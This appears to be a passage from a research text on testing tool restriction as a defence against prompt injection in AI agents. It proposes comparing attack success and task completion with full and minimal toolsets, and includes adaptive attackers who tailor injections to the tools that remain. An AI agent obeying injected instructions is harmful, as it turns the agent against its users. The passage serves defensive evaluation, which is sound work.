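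A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks and attacks, first with all its tools and then with only those it needs, and report attack success and task completion. It should also include attackers who know which tools remain and design their injections around them. Otherwise, a restriction could look effective just because the attacks relied on a tool that had been removed.
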